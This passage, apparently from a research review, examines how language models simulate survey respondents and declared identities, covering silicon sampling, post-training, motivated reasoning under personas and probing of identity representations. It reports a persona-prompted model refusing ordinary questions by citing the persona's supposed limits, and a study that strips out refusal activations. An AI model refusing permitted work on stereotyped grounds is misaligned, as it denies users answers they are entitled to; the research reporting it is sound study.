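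Such data could badly mislead a user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group as the most extreme in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. On whether the government or individuals should provide for people, real respondents with different levels of education were less than 5 points apart, but Claude's were 74 points apart. The two surveys included questions about abortion, the death penalty, the importance of God, and whether people depend too much on science and too little on faith. Chen and colleagues pooled these with the other questions to measure accuracy, so their headline figures don't show whether the models did better or worse on moral and religious matters.

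### Predicting one person's answers

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three open models could predict individuals' answers to a survey held after Taiwan's 2024 elections. For each respondent, the models received five demographic facts and the person's answers to 28 questions, then predicted the person's answers to 14 others. The prompt included the overall distribution of answers in the population but no examples of other people's complete questionnaires.

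With all that information, the best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer. A random forest, a standard statistical method, was right 58.3% of the time after training on about 960 other respondents. A simpler statistical model using only demographics was right 47.0% of the time, hardly better than always choosing the most common answer.

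The three models together were most accurate on which party would most improve welfare (67%) and least accurate on where the respondent stood between independence and unification with China (23%). The second question had eleven options, which makes an exact match harder, but the forest reached 56% on the same scale. Ku and colleagues tentatively suggest that safety training made the models hedge on a sensitive subject. They tested this by removing the part of the models' internal activity that produces refusals. Gemma 3's accuracy on the question rose from 12.0% to 18.5%, but gpt-oss's fell from 28.2% to 18.6%.

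Language models aren't the only models whose answers vary too little. The forest's answers had 72% of the real standard deviation, compared with 84 to 85% for the two better language models. The forest predicted more people's answers correctly but reflected their disagreements less well, as one would expect from the churchgoer example.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test with only demographics. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. No model beat the table on the American survey, where the table was right 59% of the time. On the World Values Survey, every model was at least 11 percentage points worse than the table. The table has the advantage of being built from real answers, but where such answers exist, a simulated respondent would have to beat the table to be worth using.

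### Right on average, wrong in every detail

In a study of cultural taste, a simulation matched a summary figure but got the pattern behind it wrong. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 9,249 people from a 2012 American survey on the arts and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer as each person a total of 60 times. The resulting 554,940 simulated respondents said which of 17 kinds of music they liked.

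Ma and colleagues measured how strongly liking one music genre is associated with liking another, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation). The average over all 136 pairs of genres was 0.264 for real people and 0.247 for simulated ones. A researcher who checked only these averages would miss the simulation's errors on individual pairs. The strength of a pair's association in the simulation was almost uncorrelated with its strength among real people (a correlation of 0.06). For blues and classic rock, the association was 0.40 among real people and 0.04 in the simulation. For hip-hop and bluegrass, it was 0.07 among real people and 0.61 in the simulation.

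The simulated respondents also liked too many genres. Real people liked 24% of them, and the simulated respondents liked 16 to 22 percentage points more. Critics of silicon samples often expect the largest errors for people who are scarce in the training text, such as poorer and less educated people and racial minorities. Here the errors were slightly larger for richer, better educated and white respondents, and all the demographic characteristics together explained only 6% of the differences in error.

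Ma and colleagues suspect that the internet contains plenty of talk about what music signifies (opera is for the elite, hip-hop for the young) but little evidence of what particular people listen to. If so, simulated groups should match real ones better on subjects that people argue about, such as party politics, than on habits they rarely discuss. Assisted dying would also be among the easier subjects, though a model that learns from arguments may overestimate how much people's positions depend on their group.

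### A check that needs no survey

A simulation can also contradict itself. If men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 on average and women rate it at 4, the average for both together must lie between 2 and 4. In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) tested whether models meet this condition by having them rate how harmful claims would be to particular groups, answering as a man, as a woman and as an average person. The claims were about abortion, illegal immigration, Black Americans and LGBTQ issues.

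The average fell between the men's and women's ratings for at least 80% of claims in only 12 of the 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt, and for at least 90% of claims in two. Nineteen of the 96 passed a stricter test, which required that one fixed mixture of men and women could account for all the averages on a topic.

Part of this test is easy to fail when a model's simulated men and women give almost the same ratings, because the average then has to land in a very narrow range and a little randomness will push it out. On abortion, GPT-5-mini's men and women differed by only 0.10 points. The opposite fault, too large a gap between men and women, was worse in older models. The gap was 3.42 points on abortion in one version of GPT-3.5, and 0.72 points in another on claims such as "A circle is round."

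A model's answers for an "average person" may not match the average of its answers for the groups it simulates. When a study of declared identities uses the average person as its baseline, a difference between the model's answers for women and for that baseline doesn't necessarily reflect a difference between women and the population.

### What post-training does to accuracy

*SimBench* compared 13 pairs of base and post-trained models. Post-training raised the score for matching real people's answers by up to 40 points where those people mostly agreed, but lowered it once their disagreement passed about 80% of the maximum entropy. In a statistical breakdown, post-training directly added about 6.5 points, probably because the models followed instructions better, and subtracted 1.7 by making their answers less varied.

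The theory of reinforcement learning offers a reason for the loss of variety. In its standard form, training moves the model towards

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β controls how closely the model must stay to its old behaviour. Suppose a base model gives one opinion 60% of the time and its opposite 40%, and the reward multiplies the first by four relative to the second. The weights become 2.4 and 0.4, or 86% and 14%. A mild preference among the raters can thus turn a divided public into a near consensus.

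However, *SimBench* asked the post-trained models to state percentages and read the base models' probabilities directly, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the task. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave both tasks to both kinds of model, using economic questions. When the models answered as individual people, all three base models were closer to real opinion than their post-trained versions, for every group tested. The base models also more accurately reproduced which groups differ most from each other (rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, against 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained versions). When the models stated percentages, the post-trained versions were usually better. Post-training therefore seems to preserve much of a model's knowledge about groups while making it harder to get at through role-play.

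Ku and colleagues' experiment suggests that refusal training isn't the main reason simulated groups answer differently from real ones. Removing refusals lowered overall accuracy by 6.1 points in gpt-oss and 2.3 in Gemma 3, and hardly changed it in Qwen3.5. The spread of answers grew in gpt-oss but shrank in the other two. Refusal training is only a small part of post-training, and the experiment left the rest in place, so it can't show how a base model would have answered.

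### What richer profiles add

The largest test of richer profiles used real people's accounts of their lives. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, then gave them surveys, economic games and experiments. In the latest version, Claude Opus 5.5 simulated each participant from different kinds of information. The table shows how often it matched the person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. Two rows are for a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, that the researchers fine-tuned on other participants' answers to the same questions.

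| Source of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always the sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model, demographics | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuned model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

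People repeat their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so that is a sensible benchmark for simulations of them. An earlier version of the study became known for reporting 85%, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains is relative to people's own consistency. On that scale, the new result is about 92% for interviews and surveys combined and 76% for demographics.

The combined information gave the best simulations in every section of the survey, and Park and colleagues list religion among the subjects on which predictions improved. The combined information also reduced the distortions found in earlier work. The link between attitudes and ideology, which had been too strong, moved 60% closer to the human level, and the spread of answers, which had been too narrow, moved 57% closer. Simulated choices in economic games did not improve and remained too rational.

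Here too, extra detail didn't always help, since the self-written paragraphs were no better than a list of demographics. The interviews asked about people's views on social issues as well as their lives. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but a person's opinion on one issue is still a good predictor of their opinion on others.

### Fine-tuning and statistical correction

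Researchers who have some human answers can train the model on them. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on country-level results from global surveys reduced error even for questions and countries the model had not seen. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) used a small pilot sample from a survey on COVID-19 misinformation. Fine-tuning did better than both prompting and statistical correction on nearly all measures of how well the simulation matched the distribution of answers, the relations between answers, and individual respondents.

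Statistical correction adjusts the final estimate without changing the model. Suppose a model simulates 10,000 people, and 70% of them support assisted dying. The researcher also asks 100 real people, and 52% support it. When the model simulates those same 100 people, 68% support it. The model overstated support by 16 points for this group, so the researcher subtracts 16 points from the original 70% to get a corrected estimate of 54%.

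The estimate differs from the plain human figure of 52% because the model found these 100 people two points less supportive than the population as a whole. If the model is right about that difference, the small sample was slightly unrepresentative, and the correction makes up for it. If the model is poor, it adds only noise. Researchers therefore give it a weight λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = λ × 70 + (52 − λ × 68)

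The estimate is 54% with λ = 1 and 52.6% with λ = 0.3. With λ = 0, it does not use the model.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried this with GPT-4o mini and three small open models on questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the estimates missed the true averages by 35 to 86%, depending on how the researchers produced the simulated answers. With 100 human answers and the best λ, the errors fell to between 2.8 and 5.4%.

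Most of the estimates' accuracy came from the 100 human respondents. The best λ, the weight given to the models' answers, averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, and the models added as much precision as 1 to 14 extra respondents would have. When Krsteski and colleagues forced λ to be 1, the estimates became less precise than those from the human answers alone. Correcting the overall average can also make the estimate for a subgroup less accurate. In the diet survey, the error fell for six of seven subgroups but rose from 4.6 to 7.3% for women.

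With 1,000 human answers available for the diet survey, the error was smallest when a fifth were used for fine-tuning and the rest for correction. Correction fixes one number but leaves each simulated person's answers as wrong as before, which may be why it did worse than fine-tuning in *Beyond the Mean*.

### How much of the error comes from the identity

A wrong answer for a group can have two sources. The model may be wrong about everyone, or it may be wrong about how the group differs from everyone else:

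error for a group = error in the overall level + error in the group's difference from that level

A simulation can misjudge how common an answer is overall or how much groups differ, and only the second error concerns the effect of the declared identity. Ma and colleagues' figures for two kinds of music show that one error can be large while the other is small. About 26% of real people liked gospel or other religious music, compared with 76 to 89% of simulated people. Yet the gap between white and other respondents was off by only 7 points (13 in reality, about 6 in the simulation), although there is less room for a gap when nearly everyone says yes. For reggae, the overall level was much closer, at 16% in reality and 7 to 14% in the simulation. But simulated white respondents were about 40 points less likely than others to like it, compared with 4 points in reality. Judged by averages alone,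 the simulation would look much worse for gospel than for reggae, even though the racial label distorted the reggae answers far more.

Failure to predict individuals is even weaker evidence. In Park and colleagues' study, a model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, but given only each person's demographics, scored just three points or so higher than always guessing the most common answer.

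The exaggerated gaps that Chen and colleagues found suggest that models use identities poorly, at least when they simulate respondents. They don't show that the models lack the knowledge to do better, nor do they show how a model would advise a user who mentions being Catholic.

A direct test on assisted dying would ask a model about it with no declared identity, with a Catholic identity, and with several levels of religious practice, then compare the shifts in its answers with the differences between those groups in a survey. *SimBench* comes closest to this design, and its models lost the most accuracy when simulating groups defined by how religious they are.

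## Whether identity changes the reasoning or only the answer

When a prompt gives a model a conservative Catholic identity and the model then opposes assisted dying, it may have reasoned differently or only given the answer it associates with conservative Catholics. Opinion surveys can't separate these possibilities, because they have no correct answers and supply no evidence to use or misuse. For example, *I Am Not Them* (Dong, Zhunis and colleagues, 2024) gave models individualist or collectivist personas, which moved them away from the opposing values about three times as far as towards the persona's own. That is a large change in stated values, but it doesn't show whether the models' reasoning changed.

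A little probability makes the distinction clearer. Someone who meets new evidence should revise their belief in a claim as follows:

odds after = odds before × strength of the evidence

The strength of evidence for a claim is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a liberal persona starts with odds of 4 to 1 that banning concealed handguns reduces crime, and a conservative persona starts with odds of 1 to 4. Both read a study whose result is three times as likely if bans work as if they don't. Each should multiply its odds by 3, giving 12 to 1 and 3 to 4. They still disagree, but identity has affected only their starting points. If the conservative persona multiplied its odds by 1.2 instead of 3, identity would also have changed how it weighed the evidence.

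An identity might also make a model worse at solving problems in general, even those in which neither side has a stake. To detect these effects, researchers need tasks that have a correct answer or in which they control the evidence.

### Motivated reasoning in people

In motivated reasoning, a person reasons towards a conclusion they want to reach, and is less accurate as a result. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, 2013) explains why politics might encourage it. One citizen's mistaken belief about gun bans has practically no effect on crime or policy, but a citizen who disagrees with friends and colleagues about guns can lose their trust.

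Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study. In one version, it compared cities that had banned concealed handguns with cities that had not:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased | Share with an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants did not see the last column, which gives the solution. Crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban, so these data favour the ban. It is easy to reach the opposite answer by comparing only the numbers in the top row (223 and 75) or only those in the first column (223 and 107). Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reversed the correct answer. Still others saw the numbers presented as results for a skin cream, a topic without political meaning.

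59% of the participants answered wrongly, more than if they had guessed. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question. On the gun control question, their skill helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the liberals and conservatives with the most numerical skill differed most in their answers.

That last finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the test with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their side, but the gap was no larger among people with more numerical skill. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, found that numerical skill increased the bias when they classified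 people by their prior attitude to the topic, but not when they classified them by political identity.

A simple model helps to interpret the gap. Suppose a fraction g of people ignore the data and give their side's answer, while the rest study the table and get it right with probability a. Then

accuracy when the data suit their side = g + (1 − g)a

accuracy when the data don't = (1 − g)a

The difference is g, no matter how good people are at the arithmetic. On this reading, about 9% of Stagnaro and colleagues' participants gave the party answer regardless of the data.

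Even then, people may have reasons other than protecting an identity. Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, point out that people asked what a study shows may instead report what they believe after reading it, and a firm belief can reasonably survive one small table mostly intact. Stagnaro and colleagues partly addressed this by accounting for prior beliefs, and the effect of political identity fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points.

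### Models that have been given a side

Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, tested eight models with eight personas covering four political and demographic attributes. They took both tasks from experiments with people. In one, the models judged whether news headlines were true. They measured discernment, or how well a model separates true headlines from false ones, which doesn't improve just because a model becomes more suspicious of every headline. Personas reduced discernment by up to 9% compared with the same models without a persona.

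The other task was to evaluate numerical evidence, including evidence on gun control. Political personas were up to 90% more likely to evaluate the gun control evidence correctly when the correct answer suited their side. Prompts designed to remove the bias were largely ineffective on both tasks.

The 90% is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. In the simple model above, the party answer would have to replace the calculation in 31% of cases to produce this increase if the language model otherwise solves half the tables, and in 47% if it otherwise solves them all. Both figures are well above the 9% for people. But the 90% is the largest effect Dash and colleagues found, and the human figure is an average, so the comparison doesn't show that language models typically exaggerate this bias.

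The results show that a political persona can change whether a model answers a question correctly, not only which opinions it gives. They don't show whether the model fails to compare 75% with 84%, or compares them correctly and then gives the wrong answer because a partisan would. A model could reasonably interpret an instruction to play a partisan as including a partisan's mistakes.

"Human-like" also has to refer to the pattern of errors, not their cause. Kahan and colleagues' explanation depends on the social consequences of disagreeing with one's friends, and a model has no friends. A more likely cause is that the training text contains many examples of partisans misreading evidence in their own favour.

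A different approach might work where the corrective prompts failed. Yu and Opfer raised people's accuracy by 75% when they drew the same data as number lines, which make the proportions visible, and this helped whether or not the data suited a person's politics. Researchers could try something similar with models by having them calculate the two percentages before they see the persona or learn what the numbers refer to.

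### Models without a side

Pate, He and colleagues (2026) appear to contradict Dash and colleagues. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, they repeated four political experiments, originally run with 8,558 people in total, on ten models and found that the models did not reproduce human motivated reasoning. However, they gave the models no persona in their main tests.

In one experiment, people read about an energy law and, in some versions, learned which parties supported it. Some expected to have to justify their party affiliation later, which made them follow their party more closely. Others expected to have to justify their opinion of the law, which did not change their views. The other experiments varied factors including how polarised the parties seemed, how strong the arguments were, and whether politics had cast doubt on the science.

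Pate and colleagues checked whether the versions that raised support among people also raised it in the models. Their measure, Kendall's tau, compares the versions two at a time. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

GPT-4o mini's correlation with people averaged 0.24 over the four experiments, so about 62% of pairs were in the same order as among people, compared with 50% by chance. Its highest correlation was 0.53, on the energy law. No model correlated strongly with people in any experiment. Many models also declined to give opinions, and only three of the ten answered often enough for Pate and colleagues to compare their policy support with people's in all four experiments.

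Dash and colleagues supplied an identity and measured whether it distorted the answer to a question with a known solution, whereas Pate and colleagues supplied cues that, like priming, affect people who already have an identity, and compared patterns of opinion. A reminder to justify one's party affiliation should have little effect on a model that has no party, so finding no effect doesn't rule out a large one when the prompt names a side. Pate and colleagues suggest that any motivation in models may depend heavily on the persona.

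A further result from Pate and colleagues complicates this reconciliation. They repeated the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes with personas that included party, ideology, age and education. The answers changed but still didn't follow the human pattern, with every correlation below 0.24. However, this experiment was a poor test of party loyalty because it mainly varied doubts about science and corrections of those doubts. A better test would combine party personas with the energy law, where people's party loyalty had a clear effect.

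### Partisans who receive a briefing

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, controlled the evidence instead of using questions with correct answers. Their human data came from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters received balanced briefing materials on five policy areas. The voters answered the same survey before and after. Wali and Tayyab described each voter to a model using party and 12 other attributes. The model answered the survey questions both with and without the briefing, and could not see its earlier answers.

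Most of the 72 questions were about policy, but five asked what participants thought of "those people" on the other side, for example whether they were thinking clearly. The table shows how much hostility changed, on a scale of 0 to 10. In a control test, two of the models read articles about pasta, gardening and chess instead of the briefing.

| | Change after policy briefing | Change after irrelevant articles |
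|---|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | |

Real voters became slightly less hostile toward opponents, while GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile. Three other models' personas also became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the voters, and DeepSeek's answers hardly changed. GPT-5.1's answers moved in the opposite direction from people's on four of the five questions about opponents, but on only 12 of the 47 about policy.

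When Wali and Tayyab replaced "those people" with a party's name and left out independents, GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile to the opposing party (+0.24) but much less critical of their own (−1.09). Gemini's personas became less hostile to the opposing party (−0.34) and more critical of their own (+0.42). In both models, the same personas with the same briefing moved in opposite directions depending on which party the question named.

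Wali and Tayyab call this self-sycophancy, which they define as conforming to the model's own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the information provided. The model would be deferring to its own idea of a Republican, for example, rather than to its user. They interpret GPT-5.1's results as reflecting a stereotype that partisans are hostile to the other side, and Gemini's as reflecting a stereotype that they favour their own.

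The interpretation of Gemini is hard to reconcile with its scores. Most of the statements are critical, so higher scores on questions about the persona's own party mean more criticism of that party, which favouritism would not produce.

In the control test, articles about pasta reduced hostility more than three times as much as the real event did, though they offer no reason to think better of political opponents. Placing a long text before the question therefore seems to have changed the scores, whatever the text was about. If any long text lowers hostility by 0.75 points, the political content added 1.25 points in GPT-5.1 and removed only 0.61 in Gemini. That would make GPT-5.1's reversal larger and Gemini's overshoot less than half as large.

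The results for GPT-5.1's independent personas are also hard to explain by a stereotype of partisan hostility. If such a stereotype caused the reversal, the reversal should have been weakest in personas without a party, but their hostility rose the most, by 0.69 points, compared with 0.37 for Democrats and 0.41 for Republicans.

Real participants also discussed the issues in moderated groups and questioned experts, while the models only read. Some of the participants' change in views may have come from meeting opponents in person, which a briefing can't reproduce.

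Wali and Tayyab note that their results would look the same whether the model had a distinct process that retrieves a stereotype and overrides the briefing, or training had simply taught it to associate certain answers with certain combinations of identity and topic. Choosing between these explanations requires measurements inside the network. They also cite Pate and colleagues as evidence that the problem may not come from post-training, but they mistake that paper's "base LLMs" for base models. The term there refers to post-trained assistants without a persona.

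### Exams taken in character

A persona can also affect how a model does on problems that aren't political. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), the best-known but now old evidence, gave four models 19 personas and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and programming. GPT-3.5 denied that disabled people are worse at mathematics when asked directly, but its accuracy across all subjects was 33% lower when it answered as a physically disabled person than when it answered as an able-bodied one.

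Religion had a similar effect. As "a Religious person", GPT-3.5 scored over 35% lower than as "a Human", and the drop was 69% on college chemistry. A stereotype that believers are ignorant of science would explain the chemistry result, but not why the atheist persona also did significantly worse on at least 20 of the 24 sets, or why the Jewish persona did much better than the generic religious one.

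For the disabled persona, 58% of the errors were refusals in which the model cited supposed limits of the persona. Other errors were ordinary mistakes that didn't mention the persona, and a user would find these much harder to notice. Telling the model not to make stereotypical assumptions had little or no effect.

An instruction that the model's responses should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona" probably contributed, since it encourages the model to guess what the persona doesn't know. But the word "religious" doesn't imply ignorance of chemistry, so the guess still came from the model.

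GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the four models, was the least affected, with significant drops for 42% of the personas. A persona counted toward this figure if it had a significant drop on just one of the 24 sets, and with so many comparisons some drops could occur by chance.

In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models, Mistral Medium 3, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, on commonsense questions and on judging the sentiment of sentences. They gave the models personas that combined age, gender and ethnicity. The personas had very small effects on accuracy overall, although they consistently made Qwen3 somewhat worse. This suggests that accuracy drops of a third are no longer typical. The evidence is only partial, because the tasks required less specialist knowledge than those in the earlier experiment and none of the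 personas were religious or disabled.

### Explanations written in character

Yang and colleagues also examined the reasons that models gave. In their main test, the models labelled 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, and listed the words that justified the label. The 21 personas each had a single attribute, such as "Muslim" or a political view. Human annotators had already marked the words they considered decisive, and the researchers scored the overlap as

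F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that the annotators also marked, and recall is the share of the annotators' words that the model found. If a model lists five words and three of them are among the annotators' four, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

Most personas improved Mistral's labels, but nearly all of them made its choice of words worse. The better labels may not reflect better reasoning. All three models judged posts too harshly, but less so with the most accurate personas, which included the right-wing and atheist ones. A persona that makes a model less likely to call a post hateful will correct some of these errors even if the model understands the posts no better.

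The researchers also measured how much personas agreed with each other, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than expected by chance.

| | Political personas: labels | Political personas: words | Religious personas: labels | Religious personas: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
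| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

In Mistral and Qwen3, political personas agreed more on which words mattered than on how to label the post. Political identity seems to have changed the label more than the words cited as evidence for it. The two kinds of agreement can only be compared loosely, because the labels are ordered and the word choices aren't, and because the relevant words in a hateful post are often obvious to everyone. Religious personas mostly agreed on the labels too, except in Qwen3.

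The longer reasoning that the models wrote before answering did change with the persona. They wrote much simpler prose as a persona with no formal education than as one with higher education. For one post that seemed to mock white South Africans, the reasoning ended with the label "offensive" under the left-wing persona and "normal" under the right-wing persona. But writing this reasoning is also part of playing the persona, so a model can produce a plausible argument for a label that it would have chosen anyway.

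### Whether longer reasoning brings answers closer to people's

If personas make models fall back on stereotypes, letting the models reason before answering might help. Wali and Tayyab had their models reply with only a number, a format poorly suited to testing reasoning. When they let Gemini reason step by step, its answers no longer moved in the wrong direction on any of the questions about opponents, but still overshot the human change by a factor of 5.7. Wali and Tayyab report no such test for GPT-5.1, whose reversal was the more striking failure.

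Similarly, Pate and colleagues found that asking five models for their reasons generally made their answers more coherent but no more like people's. In most cases, the models' support for a policy followed their own ratings of the arguments more closely. In one experiment, the correlation between the two in GPT-4o mini rose from 0.53 to 0.79, which is about the same as in people. But the models' opinions still didn't change between versions of an experiment as people's did. *SimBench* likewise found that letting models think for longer did not improve their simulations.

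Training can do more. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of a model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. Each copy first learned from examples to write a short argument before answering a policy question. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for giving the same answer as the candidate, party or voter it represented. On questions the copies had not seen, this second stage improved the match in eight of nine combinations of model and country, by 1.4 to 6.5 points on a 100-point scale. Llama 3.1 8B got 2.1 points worse on American voters. The best score for American voters was only 45, compared with 33 for random answers. The Swiss copies were on average more conservative than the candidates they represented.

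The copies wrote arguments both before and after the second stage, so the gain may come from the extra training on a person's answers rather than from the reasoning itself. The prompts also named only a country. Each copy learned its person's views from dozens of answers, far more information than a declared identity provides.

The training also did not reward the model for giving the person's actual reasons. One copy of Llama, trained to match a right-wing American voter's answers, changed its answer on whether it matters that some people have better chances in life than others. Before training, it argued that this was a serious problem because people should have equal opportunity. Afterwards, it argued that some inequality is needed as an incentive, so long as everyone has access to opportunities. The new answer matched the voter's, but nobody had asked the voter to give reasons.

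## Whether identity is represented inside the model and used in its answers

A model's written reasons can't settle how deeply an identity affects it, because writing them is part of playing the persona. Researchers can look instead at activations, the numbers the network computes between reading the prompt and producing an answer. The claim that a model represents an identity "deeply" in its activations could mean any of three things:

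- Readable: the activations reveal which group the prompt named, or how that group tends to answer.
- Faithfully arranged: groups that think alike in life have similar activations, and groups that disagree have dissimilar ones.
- Used: the model's answers depend on this information, so changing it changes the answers.

In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) found that group information in one model was readable and often well arranged, but had little influence on the model's answers.

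Even strong evidence that the model uses the declared identity in its answers would not show whether its values had changed. Its values would have changed if the process that normally makes it favour one option now made it favour another. The model could instead be playing a part, working out what the character would say while its usual preferences stayed the same.

### How researchers read and alter activations

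A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. In Mistral-7B, the model Robbani studied, the list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, each of which adds to these numbers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a head can carry the word "Catholic" from the start of a prompt to the place where the answer will appear. Mistral-7B has 32 heads in each layer, or 1,024 in total. The MLP processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, a final step called the unembedding turns the list into a score for every possible next token.

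A probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict something from activations. The usual kind is linear:

prediction = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … + b

The x's are activations, and the researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples without changing the network. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain the information in a simple form. But just as a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand without the hand using that estimate, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

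Activation patching tests whether a model uses identity information in its answers. Suppose two prompts differ only in the words "Democrat" and "Republican". The researcher runs the Democrat prompt and saves one component's activations, then runs the Republican prompt and replaces that component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards the Democrat answer, the component carries identity information that affects the output. If the answer doesn't change, the component may be irrelevant, or other components may carry the same information.

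In steering, a related method, researchers add a direction, often a probe's weights, to the model's activations as it writes. Because they set the direction's strength themselves, steering shows how it can affect the output more than how it normally does.

### What probes can read

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes on models' activations after users had introduced themselves. In every model, the probes identified the user's demographic group with 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers. This is easy to achieve when the user has stated the group, since the model only has to retain a word from the prompt.

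Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained probes on explicit statements of identity and then applied them to prompts with only indirect cues. The gender and race that the probes predicted from names agreed with census data, and their predictions from occupations followed the real make-up of the workforce. These representations also influenced the models' career advice, so an inferred identity may affect a model's reply even when the user never declares one.

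Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three small chat models to write statements in the voice of each of 552 American politicians. They trained a separate probe on each attention head to predict the politician's ideology score, which political scientists calculate from voting records. For politicians not used in training, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores, compared with about 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores.

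Kim, Evans and Schein checked whether the models had memorised the politicians' scores, which was possible because the prompts contained little besides the politician's name. They applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts for statements by 400 news outlets. The probes' predictions still correlated with human ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.72 to 0.80, which a memorised list of politicians could not explain.

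They then used the probes to steer the models' statements. Each prompt gave the model one of nine issues and the opening words "I believe that". Pushing the most predictive attention heads in the conservative direction made the statements more conservative. The correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 in Llama 2 and about 0.4 in the other two models. The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion, and weakest on free speech and trust in science.

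These models have an internal left–right scale that can affect what they write. But the researchers found it by having the models speak as named politicians, and a model needs such a scale to play those roles. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a shift toward the conservative end of the scale changes the model's values or only the voice it writes in.

### Whether groups are arranged as they are in life

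A probe can identify conservative Catholics and liberal Catholics separately without showing whether the model treats them as similar. Robbani studied these relations between groups, using Pew survey answers from 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. There were six kinds of groups, and Robbani compared only groups of the same kind.

The comparison has four steps:

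1. For each pair of groups, measure the Wasserstein distance between their real answers to each question, and average it over up to 300 questions.
2. Describe each group to the model in four different wordings, and record the activations at the last token.
3. For each pair of groups, measure the distance between their activations, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity.
4. Rank the pairs by both distances and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

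Robbani calls this correlation fidelity. It is different from algorithmic fidelity, because it concerns activations and not answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose a question offers "agree", "neither" and "disagree". In one group the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, and in another they are 40%, 20% and 40%. To turn one set of answers into the other, a fifth of the people have to move two steps, so the distance is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Averaging such distances over many questions might give the following for four groups:

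| Pair | Distance in surveys | Rank | Distance in activations | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic Republicans and Protestant Republicans | 0.10 | 1 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Catholic Democrats and atheist Democrats | 0.20 | 2 | 0.06 | 3 |
| Catholic Democrats and Catholic Republicans | 0.30 | 3 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Catholic Democrats and Protestant Republicans | 0.35 | 4 | 0.09 | 5 |
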